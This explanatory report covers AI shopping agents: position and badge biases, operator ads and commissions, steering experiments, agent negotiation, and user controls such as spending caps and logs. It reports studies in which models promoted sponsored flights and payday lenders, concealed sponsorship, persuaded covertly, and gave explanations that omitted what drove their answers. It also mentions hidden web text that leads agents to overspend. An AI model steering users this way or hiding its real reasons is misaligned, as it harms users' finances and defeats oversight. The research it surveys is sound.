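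A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Being in the top row multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.4 in August 2025 and by 1.9 in September. The effect was stable for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 over the same period.

For sellers, this makes income less predictable and testing more valuable. The mousepad title that gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 gained 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Gemini result was not statistically significant. A seller would have to test each listing on each major model and test again after updates. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, so they may gain an advantage unrelated to their products.

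For buyers, the main risk is that agents using the same model make the same mistakes. A misleading description that fools one shopper in ten has a limited effect, but one that fools a widely used model can mislead most of that model's users on the same day. The reward for finding such a description also grows with the number of users. Using several models would limit the damage, as long as they have different weaknesses. The models favoured different columns, which suggests that their position biases differ. Their responses to badges and claims of popularity differ less, since these swayed most of the models in these studies in the same direction.

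An individual buyer would find it hard to notice any of this, because the laptop works and the buyer never sees what the agent would have chosen if the page had listed the products in a different order. The pattern appears only across thousands of purchases. Allouah and colleagues therefore propose public profiles that list how strongly each model responds to position, badges, prices and ratings. Someone would have to repeat the measurements after every update, and sellers would also learn from the profiles which weaknesses to exploit.

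## Whose interests does the agent serve?

Shops and sellers try to influence an agent from outside, but its operator, the company that runs it, can influence it more directly by writing its instructions, deciding which shops it can search and signing the deals that pay for the service. Agents are expensive to run, and if users don't cover the cost, the money often has to come from companies that want to sell to those users.

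### How the conflict arises

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, describe the conflict with two formulas, one for the user and one for the operator:

U_user = (V − c) / w
U_operator = B + r · c

V is the product's value to the user, c is its price and w is the user's total wealth. B is the operator's basic profit on a sale, and r is the operator's commission rate. A higher price makes the user worse off and the operator better off, as long as the user still buys.

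Suppose two flights are equally good. One costs $600 and pays no commission, and the other costs $1,200 and pays the operator 10%. An operator that steers a traveller to the second flight earns $120, while the traveller spends $600 more than necessary. Both would be better off if the traveller paid the operator $200 for impartial advice. That deal is hard to make, because the traveller can't easily check afterwards whether the advice was impartial.

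A sponsored result on a search page involves the same commission but does less harm, because the traveller who sees the $1,200 flight at the top also sees the $600 flight two lines below and can ignore the first. An agent that books the $1,200 flight shows the traveller only that price, which may look normal. Search pages also hide options, since few people open the fifth page, but they leave people some alternatives to compare.

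Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Evolution of Digital Search* that delegation in general removes a natural check on errors and manipulation, because the person no longer reads the results. The agent could keep the full list for inspection, but they expect that users typically wouldn't look at it. Checking every decision would also use up the time that delegating saved.

### How assistants earned money in late 2026

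OpenAI shows ads to people on ChatGPT's Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that the ads are labelled, appear separately from the answer and do not influence it. People who don't want ads can upgrade to a more expensive plan, or stay on the Free plan and accept fewer messages a day. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, someone who asks about mattresses may see a mattress ad based on that question, their rough location and their device. OpenAI did not yet use ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations to choose ads.

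*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the official policies of several assistants and finds that those that carry ads are similarly cautious. Perplexity offers product cards and direct purchases, which are not sponsored. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations and unrequested product placements.

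These policies mostly concern ads that people see. An ad below an answer is worth little if the agent completes the purchase and nobody reads the page. The operator would then need another source of income, or it could let advertising influence the agent's choice, which Rothschild and colleagues consider possible.

Transaction fees are the main alternative. Meta's Muse agents are free to use, and Meta is relying on fees from the purchases they make to offset the cost, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). If every shop paid the same percentage, Meta would have no reason to prefer one shop over another, but it would still earn more when users bought something expensive, and nothing when the best advice was not to buy. If rates differed, it would also gain by favouring the shops that paid most. The shopping service Daydream takes a 20% commission, according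 to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025).

Fees can't have brought in much so far. Landymore reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025. A 5% fee on all those agent orders would have come to $1 million. Stripe is only one payment processor, but an operator that offers its agents for free would need far more purchases, higher fees or some other income.

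Retailers also run their own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, and earn money when these sell more. Amazon has said that Rufus would add $10 billion to its sales in a year, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* suggests that the company may have to show that Rufus does not favour Amazon's own goods. People who open a shop's assistant probably expect it to sell them things, as a salesperson would. The shop's interest is easier to miss when one assistant hands over to another. If a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Sparky takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The shopper may not notice the change from an assistant that can compare shops to one that belongs to a shop.

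### Why some retailers block outside agents

Retailers differ in how much access they give other companies' agents. PYMNTS reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. The fashion company Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own, and has sued Perplexity over an agent that shopped on its site.

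EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that retailers fear losing advertising revenue and the advantage they get from customer data. Large online shops charge sellers for prominent positions, and sellers pay because shoppers look there. An agent that reads forty listings through a data connection may never load the page with the ads. The agents in the ACES experiments were also slightly less likely to choose a product labelled "Sponsored".

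Retailers also lose data, though this loss is less visible. A person who browses for a laptop leaves a record of searches, products viewed and products abandoned, which the shop can use to target its ads. An agent may leave only a query and an order. Under Google's commerce protocol, the retailer remains the seller of record, so it still has the sale and the customer's order, but no record of the browsing that would have come before them.

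Retailers could also lose bargaining power. If people start every purchase with an assistant, the assistant's operator can charge shops for access to customers who used to visit them directly. Amazon has the most to lose from this and perhaps the least to gain from letting agents use its site. About 61 million US consumers begin their shopping research with AI, according to PYMNTS, but 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were still made on Amazon's website. A smaller retailer may gain more from the new customers agents bring than it loses in advertising revenue.

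Blocking an agent affects its user even if the agent is completely loyal. An agent that can't access Amazon will pick the best laptop from the remaining shops, and unless it mentions that Amazon was excluded, the user may think it searched everywhere.

### Whether steering works and whether people notice

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people discussed two products with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers instructed the assistant to ask about people's preferences and subtly steer them towards one product without lying. They varied which product it favoured, and estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other one. About 39% did not notice the steering, and it also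 worked on those who did. But the purchase was hypothetical and there were only two products, so the experiment shows that steering is possible but gives little evidence of how strong it would be in a real shop.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a choice closer to a real purchase. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A randomly selected fifth of the books on display were sponsored, so people who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

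| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

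Detection accuracy is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant, so replacing a search page with a chatbot did little by itself. Most of the difference came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. Sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this could be due to chance.

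The labels may have failed because much of the persuasion concerned the other four books, and a label on the sponsored book doesn't show that the model undersold the rest. The models' descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, while books without a sponsor got caveats or a flat summary. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model used these tactics more. Because the models chose their own tactics, this correlation doesn't establish that the tactics caused the choices.

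The participants do not seem to have ended up with books they valued less. They could exchange their book for $1, and about a third kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Many novels suit the same reader about equally well, and sponsorship was random, so steering did people little harm here. The harm would be much greater if the sponsored option were twice the price.

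Wu and colleagues tested that case without human participants. They gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative, and 18 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

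The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when a user asked to book with one airline and the model brought up a sponsored rival, the model left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed the sponsorship in this second test, although it had one of the lowest rates of recommending the sponsored flight. Telling a model to serve only the customer helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often after such an instruction.

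These models did what the operator had suggested, as a human travel agent with the same employer might. The experiment measures how readily a model promotes the operator's interests to the user, but it does not measure how many operators give such instructions. Newer models have replaced most of those tested.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models, and the main pattern held. It also tested models instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer short, very expensive loans, while advising people in financial distress. Both OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 95.8% of trials.

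An operator can also steer people through the questions its assistant asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair, B, is far more comfortable, pair A is far better on a third attribute, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether the user cares more about comfort or battery life. A user who cares most about the third attribute honestly answers "comfort", and the recommender picks B, even though it has no information about the sponsorship. On Li's scale, B is worth 0.525 to this user and A is worth 0.760.

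In 40 simulated cases, assistants instructed to ask one-sided questions of this kind raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. Telling the assistant only that the platform would profit from one product changed no choices. Li used invented preferences and no human shoppers, so the size of the effect means little. However, an AI judge reviewed 20 of the one-sided conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the user's answers. An auditor who checked only whether the recommendation matched the conversation would have missed the problem.

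### When the buyer and the seller both have agents

An agent can also fail its user by negotiating poorly. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude models traded employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

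The company ran the market four times in parallel. In the version that counted and in one other, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. On average, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

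The people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. When they chose, they had seen the results of all four markets but did not know which model had represented them in each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, so users could not make up for a weak model with tougher instructions.

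The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and the agents' behaviour may change when a professional seller has money at stake. Other studies disagree about how much the model matters. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger Qwen models obtained bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The seller's model affected the result more than the buyer's, which puts shoppers at a disadvantage because a large retailer can afford a good model. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between a model's size and its success in negotiations.

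*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found an advantage for a buyer using a weaker model. In a simulated supply chain, GPT-4o-mini earned the buyer an expected $2,782, compared with $2,059 for GPT-5.2, although the weaker model made more irrational deals and failed to reach a deal more often. The more capable model tended to settle on balanced terms, which may be good in a mediator, but a buyer who pays for an agent probably wants a lower price. So the stronger model isn't always the better representative, and the clearest evidence that stronger models do represent people better comes from a single company's staff.

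A buyer's agent can also reveal how much its user is willing to pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave an agent a written description of a consumer and let it talk to a seller. The seller could estimate the most that the consumer would pay from the conversation alone. If one shopper would pay up to $50 more than another, the seller's estimate would be nearly $50 higher. Alavi and Nozari conclude that better instructions can't prevent this, because the agent reveals the information by acting in character for its user. A less detailed description of the user would reveal less to the seller, but it would also make the agent's choices less personal.

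Most shops have fixed prices, so for now bargaining matters mainly for purchases such as second-hand goods and building work. It could spread if shops start to adjust their offers to the agent requesting them.

### Would competition and reputation restrain operators?

An operator that cheats its users risks losing them, which is the main reason to doubt that steering will be common. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) adds that a general assistant comparing many brands has no reason to put one merchant's revenue first. It proposes that merchants who want a salesperson run separate agents that openly act for them. The companies' behaviour partly supports this view. OpenAI keeps ads apart from ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic has publicly promised not to run ads, which would be embarrassing to go back on.

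A simple calculation shows how strong the restraint could be. Let g be what the operator gains from steering one purchase, L the future income it loses if a customer leaves, and q the chance that the steering makes the customer leave. Steering pays only if

g > q · L

If steering gains the operator $5 and a customer is worth $200, steering loses money on average once q, the probability that the customer catches it and leaves, exceeds 2.5%. Operators might therefore avoid steering even if very few customers ever caught them.

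The weak point is q, since a customer has to notice the steering, blame the operator and then switch. Only 14.6% of the participants who talked to the concealing chatbot reported any bias. Customers would not notice a decline in general quality either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that weaving ads into a chatbot's replies lowered its performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. In Anthropic's market, people who got worse terms were about as satisfied as everyone else.

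Competition restrains operators best when customers can see what they are doing, such as placing ads beneath an answer. It can also restrain hidden steering if a journalist or researcher exposes it, because the operator may then lose many customers at once. The models in Wu and colleagues' tests differed widely, which suggests that these customers would have better options to switch to. But exposing hidden steering depends on outsiders being able to test the agents that people actually use, including the instructions that operators normally keep secret.

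### Remedies

If users pay the full cost through subscriptions, the operator needs less money from sellers, but it can still take commissions. A flat fee gives the operator one more reason to skimp on the agent's reasoning. If better models cost more, people with less money may get both ads and an agent that negotiates less well.

**Disclosure.** Labels are easy to add and probably worth having, but they did little in the book experiment, and they may not reach the user. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for ads in the results that outside tools send to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They found evidence of ads on only 0.57% of 101,363 open servers. But only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they examined carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the ad links hid their destination. Even when a tool supplies a label, the model may not pass it on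 to the user.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard data field that marks each ad and names the advertiser. The user's app would display this information regardless of what the model wrote, so labels would no longer be lost. The field wouldn't reveal an unlabelled commission unless someone compared the declarations with the links, and it can't mark a one-sided question.

A doctor or lawyer knows more than the client and could exploit this, so the law makes them fiduciaries, with a duty of loyalty that requires them to act in the client's interest. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues for designing conversational agents on the same principle. The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has a similar duty, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers how it might apply to software. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the duty includes passing on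 all the benefits of an agent's actions to the person it acts for. Read strictly, this would give the traveller the $120 commission on the expensive flight, leaving the operator no reason to recommend it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* suggests that secret instructions from the operator could also breach the duty if they conflicted with the user's.

Requiring the agent to be loyal to its user is the most direct remedy, because it covers questions, omissions and weak bargaining as well as ads. It is also the hardest to verify. A tester could repeat the same request many times while randomly changing which seller pays the operator. A loyal agent's choices should not change with the payments. An outsider could run this test only with the operator's cooperation or a legal right to inspect its systems. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of the instructions that operators give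 their models. Strict loyalty would also disadvantage some people on the other side of a deal, since an agent seeking the best legal price for its user will sometimes get it from a private seller who has a weaker agent.

**User-owned agents.** A person could run a downloadable model on their own computer and write its instructions themselves, so no operator would earn a commission. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) simulates a market in which people tell an agent what they need before they choose a platform, and platforms then compete for their attention. Owning the agent removes the operator's conflict of interest, but few people would want to maintain one. Shops can also still block the agent, tools can still send it ads, and some open models have been highly vulnerable to hidden instructions.

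Users of ordinary assistants have a much simpler defence, which is to ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. When Maier and colleagues added a short request for one, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% with the downloadable models and from 53.0% to zero with the two OpenAI models. The table probably works because it puts the two prices side by side. The model was given both flights in this test, so a table would help less if the operator had left the cheaper flight out of the search.

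## What control does the user keep, and can the user see why the agent chose?

Users can weaken an operator's influence on their own by asking for a neutral comparison table. Most other controls depend on what the operator has built, and they apply at different times. A user can set rules before the agent starts, correct what it remembers, refuse a purchase or return the product. After a bad purchase, the user has to know what went wrong to choose the right control, so control depends partly on how much of the decision they can see.

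### Goals and standing rules

Users first control an agent through their request. With dots, the personal agents in ChatGPT, users can also decide what the agent may do on its own and redirect it during a task, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, where users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

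Some rules are much easier to enforce than others. Software can enforce "Ask me before booking anything non-refundable" because it can check whether a booking is refundable. "Buy from reliable brands" still leaves the agent to decide what counts as reliable. A rule about the agent's own reasoning is even weaker. In the ACES experiments, telling models to ignore a product's position barely reduced its effect on their choices.

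In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent for a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the user did not get the holiday they wanted.

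Google's Agent Payments Protocol stores what a user asked for and approved in cryptographically signed mandates. As Wagman points out, the signature proves what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood it. Wagman's remedy is a fuller mandate that would also record the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept and the conditions under which the agent must come back and ask. It would have prevented the non-refundable flights, but it would help less with trade-offs the user has never thought about, which are common in purchases people make once every few years.

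### Reading and correcting the profile

A conventional recommender may store a person's taste as a list of numbers such as (0.9, 0.1), which nobody can usefully correct. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed storing it as ordinary text that is "scrutable", meaning that people can inspect and correct it. A profile could read "likes slow crime dramas, dislikes gore, watches cartoons only with the children". Radlinski and colleagues argued that this would also make systems less dependent on noisy signals such as clicks and let people take their profile from one service to another.

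They argued for a research direction and did not test a system. A year later, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) provided some support in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders for Language- and Item-based Preferences*. They collected written preferences and item ratings from the same people. A language model using the written preferences did about as well as conventional methods using the ratings, as long as each person had rated only a few items. A short text therefore seems to hold enough information to recommend items to a new user, but it's less clear that it can replace years of viewing history.

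An editable text profile gives the user control only if the recommendations depend on it. A platform could generate a readable summary from its numerical data about the user but still rank items using only that data. Deleting "likes crime dramas" would then change the summary but not the recommendations. Users can test this by making a large edit and checking whether their recommendations change.

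ChatGPT's memory is only partly editable in this sense. OpenAI describes its memory summary as a high-level view that doesn't necessarily include every detail the system can draw on. Dots offer less control: they share memories with ChatGPT, but users can't view, delete or directly change individual dot memories, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's help pages from December. If a dot has stored an outdated preference for a 17-inch laptop, the user can correct it but can't open a list to confirm that the old preference has gone. This gap is odd because a dot can spend money, so a wrong memory can cost more there than in an ordinary chat.

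Correcting the agent's profile of a user also doesn't change the profiles that shops keep. If a shop has inferred that the user likes expensive laptops, it will still put those laptops at the top of the list it sends to the agent.

### Telling a feed what to show

Some large platforms now accept instructions in plain words. In December 2025 Meta introduced Your Algorithm on Instagram, which shows people the topics Instagram has inferred for their Reels (short videos) and lets them type in what they want more or less of. Meta's Threads followed in early 2026 with Dear Algo. A user publishes a post that starts with those words and describes what they want to see, and the feed adjusts for three days. Spotify began testing prompted playlists in December 2025. A listener describes a playlist, and Spotify fills it using the description and their listening history. The listener can have it refresh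 daily or weekly.

These controls change the subject matter but not the platform's objective. If someone asks Instagram for more woodworking, the platform still has to choose among thousands of woodworking videos, and it can choose the ones that keep people watching longest. A request to "show me things I'll be glad I watched" is much harder to satisfy, because the platform does not observe whether people are glad. Dear Algo requests are also public, which will put people off asking for fewer posts about divorce or illness.

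The best experiments on whether feed controls work tested YouTube's older feedback buttons. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Ricks and McCrosky at the Mozilla Foundation recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different signal in each group, and no signal in the control group. The researchers counted later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

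Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a very different result for the last button in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Their automated accounts watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single control to try to remove it from their recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average, although it had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. The two studies measured different things, but persistence probably explains much of the gap. A program will press the same button on every unwanted video, while a person presses it occasionally and keeps watching other things that may lead the system to recommend the topic again.

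Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is a little under half of the whole sample. Controls that accept plain-language requests should require less persistence, since one sentence can cover a whole topic, but they won't help people who don't know about them.

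### Putting an agent in front of the platform

A user can have their own agent reorder the platform's recommendations instead of asking the platform to change its ranking. *iAgent* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind and describes the agent as a shield between the user and the recommender. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent works out what it implies, looks up outside information if necessary and reorders the platform's list. It then compares the new list with the original to catch items that the language model has invented or dropped.

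A second version, i²Agent, also keeps a profile of each user, which it updates only from that user's feedback. Conventional models learn from all users together, so the habits of heavy users can dominate the recommendations that occasional users get. On four datasets of books, films and local businesses, i²Agent improved ranking scores by an average of 16.6% over the best existing methods. It also helped less active users and reduced the tendency to keep recommending similar items.

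A language model wrote the instructions in these datasets from people's reviews. The results therefore show that an agent can follow a clear instruction better than a platform that has only records of past behaviour, but they don't show that people would write such instructions. The agent only reorders the platform's candidates, so it can't recommend an item the platform left out. It protects the user only if whoever runs it has no stake in the ranking, which is doubtful for an assistant that earns commissions.

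### Spending caps

A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose and doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported in June that Visa and OpenAI planned to let users set caps, restrict merchants and decide which purchases need approval. The Canadian broadcaster Global News reported that OpenAI would also let agents use people's cards only at merchants it had approved.

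The payment system can enforce a spending cap even if the model malfunctions. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a technical standard for merchants and payment companies, gives each payment token a maximum amount and an expiry date. If hidden text on a web page causes the agent to try to spend $3,000, a token with a limit of $950 will not cover it. A rule written into the agent's instructions gives weaker protection, because the same text may also cause the agent to ignore the rule.

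But a cap doesn't improve the agent's choice. An agent with a $950 limit can still buy the wrong laptop for $949, and Wagman's ruined holiday stayed within its budget. Ten $90 orders would also all pass under a $100 cap on each purchase, so users need a weekly or monthly limit as well. ChatGPT Wallet launched without standing limits of this kind. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to set limits on spending, categories or time periods later, when they hand over purchases entirely.

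### Approving a purchase

For now, the Wallet relies on approval, since OpenAI requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI introduced the Wallet through dots and designed it for use there and in its work and coding agents, ChatGPT Work and Codex.

The user reviews the order and its cost, then confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a token only after this confirmation, with its own number, security code and expiry date. The merchant charges the token and the charge goes to the real card, as Pogorelec explains. Each approval also leaves a record of the purchase the user allowed, according to Constantin.

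Lin and colleagues include asking for confirmation among the actions an agent can choose, so the agent can also choose not to ask. In the Wallet, the agent must ask for confirmation before it can get the token it needs to pay.

A user who reviews the items and the total can catch the wrong screen size or an extra warranty, but won't see the lighter laptop that the agent passed over. A fingerprint proves that the user was there, not that they read anything. The user can refuse, but a refusal without a reason gives the agent little information. "No, too heavy" is more useful because it adds the condition missing from the request.

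Approvals for other actions can last much longer. Since 2 December 2026, a dot has been able to sign in to supported websites with a saved login once the user agrees. According to Xcelcor, it then stays signed in until the session expires, so the user doesn't have to approve the login at every visit. A separate setting controls which sites the dot may open. With the cautious option, the dot asks before opening each new site. OpenAI advises against the option that always allows access. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password.

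Wagman argues that users will not keep approving every purchase, and shouldn't, because an agent that needs approval is only a faster checkout button. That seems too harsh for a laptop, where an agent that reads forty listings saves the user an evening and the user only has to tap once to approve. The argument is stronger for printer paper, which takes hardly any searching. Shoppers seem less eager than Wagman to give up approval. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that payment companies are racing to shape AI shopping while consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money. However, there is evidence that people often stop reading what they approve.

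### Undoing a choice and switching the agent off

After the purchase, the user depends mostly on the merchant. Under the Wallet, businesses still control delivery and returns, and the card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as a defective item. A laptop that works but is too heavy is not defective, so the user can return it only if the shop accepts returns. Some purchases, such as a non-refundable flight, may be impossible to undo, and the approval step is then the last useful control.

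Agents can make returns and refunds less tedious. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Many people would not bother to do this themselves. If agents make returns easy enough, mistaken purchases will cost users less, but shops will bear more of the cost and may tighten their policies.

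Users can also pause or delete a dot from its menu. Pausing doesn't undo anything the dot has already done, and users have to sign it out of websites separately, by clearing the cookies in its browser. That browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so closing a laptop or uninstalling an app doesn't stop the dot.

### Stated reasons and real causes

An agent that buys laptop B may explain that B is light and well rated. That description can be true even if the agent chose B mainly because it was in the top row, and even if a better laptop never appeared in the search. Users can check the description by opening the listing, but it is much harder to check why the agent chose B, because language models can give plausible reasons that had little influence on their answers.

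Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A), and in some tests accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points when biasing features of this kind pointed to a wrong answer. The models still gave step-by-step arguments for their answers, but of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

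Models that reason at length before they answer did better, but still did poorly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both studies used exam-style questions and models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages don't transfer to a shopping agent in late 2026. The studies do show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what caused an answer. A shopping agent affected by a product's position would be much like the models that had learned to favour (A).

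Experiments can measure what causes an agent's choices by changing one feature and keeping the rest fixed. They show how often a feature matters, but usually can't explain a single purchase. In the ACES experiments, an "Overall Pick" badge would raise Claude Sonnet 4's chance of buying a certain product from 10% to 24.3%. If the badge never stops the agent from buying the product, then (24.3 − 10) / 24.3, or about 59%, of its purchases of the badged product would not have happened without the badge, but nobody can tell whether a given buyer's purchase is one of them.

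A user could try a small version of this experiment by asking the agent to choose again with the list reversed. A different answer would suggest that position affected the choice, but agents can also change their answers when the order stays the same. In Visa's test, models passed all three attempts at the same scenario only about a third of the time. The user would have to repeat each order several times to separate the effect of position from chance, which is too much work when buying one laptop.

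### Options the user never sees

The agent's explanation covers only the options it considered. A laptop can be left out because a shop ranked it on the fifth page, the agent's search words didn't match the listing, or the agent filtered it out for lacking a stated battery life. The last case is the easiest to fix because the agent already has a list of rejected products. It could show the best few with the reason for each rejection, so a user could see that a 1.2 kg laptop was rejected only because the seller didn't list its battery life.

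The agent can't put a product it never found on such a list, but it can at least name the places it did not search. These now include airlines as well as shops. Constantin reports that United Airlines said in November 2026 it would block agents from booking tickets.

### What a decision log can prove

Dots now have an Activity view, which lists what the agent is doing and has done, and users can open a task to see each step. With this view and the Wallet's record of approvals, users can check many facts, such as whether the agent visited a second shop or whether they approved the warranty.

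*Who Are We Recommending To?* proposes a fuller record of the recommendations the agent received, its intermediate reasoning and the actions it took. The recommendations and actions deserve more trust than the reasoning because ordinary software can record them as they happen. The language model generates the reasoning and may omit factors that influenced the model, as the hint experiments showed, so an accurate log can still contain an unfaithful explanation.

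The most useful log would let someone rerun the decision. It would need to include the search results in their original order, with badges and prices, as well as the instructions the agent was given and the exact model version. An investigator could then shuffle the results, rerun the choice a hundred times and see how often the agent still chose laptop B. A log that only records "searched two shops, bought laptop B" wouldn't allow this test. Operators have some reason to resist keeping such a detailed log, since it would also expose any instruction to favour a sponsor.

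*Who Are We Recommending To?* also suggests measuring how often people override or interrupt the agent and how long they take to decide. A high override rate is a clear sign of trouble. A low rate could mean that the agent chooses well or that users have stopped checking its choices, so an operator shouldn't treat it as evidence of satisfaction.

### How much checking is worthwhile?

Checking everything defeats the purpose of delegation, and checking nothing leaves mistakes in place. Rothschild and colleagues accept the first point and conclude that delegation needs ways to verify agents that don't rely on the user inspecting each decision. The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. A check is worth making if

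p · d · L > c

where p is the chance that the agent chose badly, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss that catching it would avoid, and c is the cost of the user's time. Suppose that 10% of an agent's laptop choices are bad, that each bad one costs the user $300, and that the user values an hour at $20. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is probably realistic.

| Check | Time | Cost of time | Chance of catching a bad choice | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
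|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at the approval screen | 20 seconds | $0.11 | 20% | $6 | $5.89 |
| Compare with the best rejected laptops | 6 minutes | $2 | 50% | $15 | $13 |
| Repeat the search | 1 hour | $20 | 80% | $24 | $4 |

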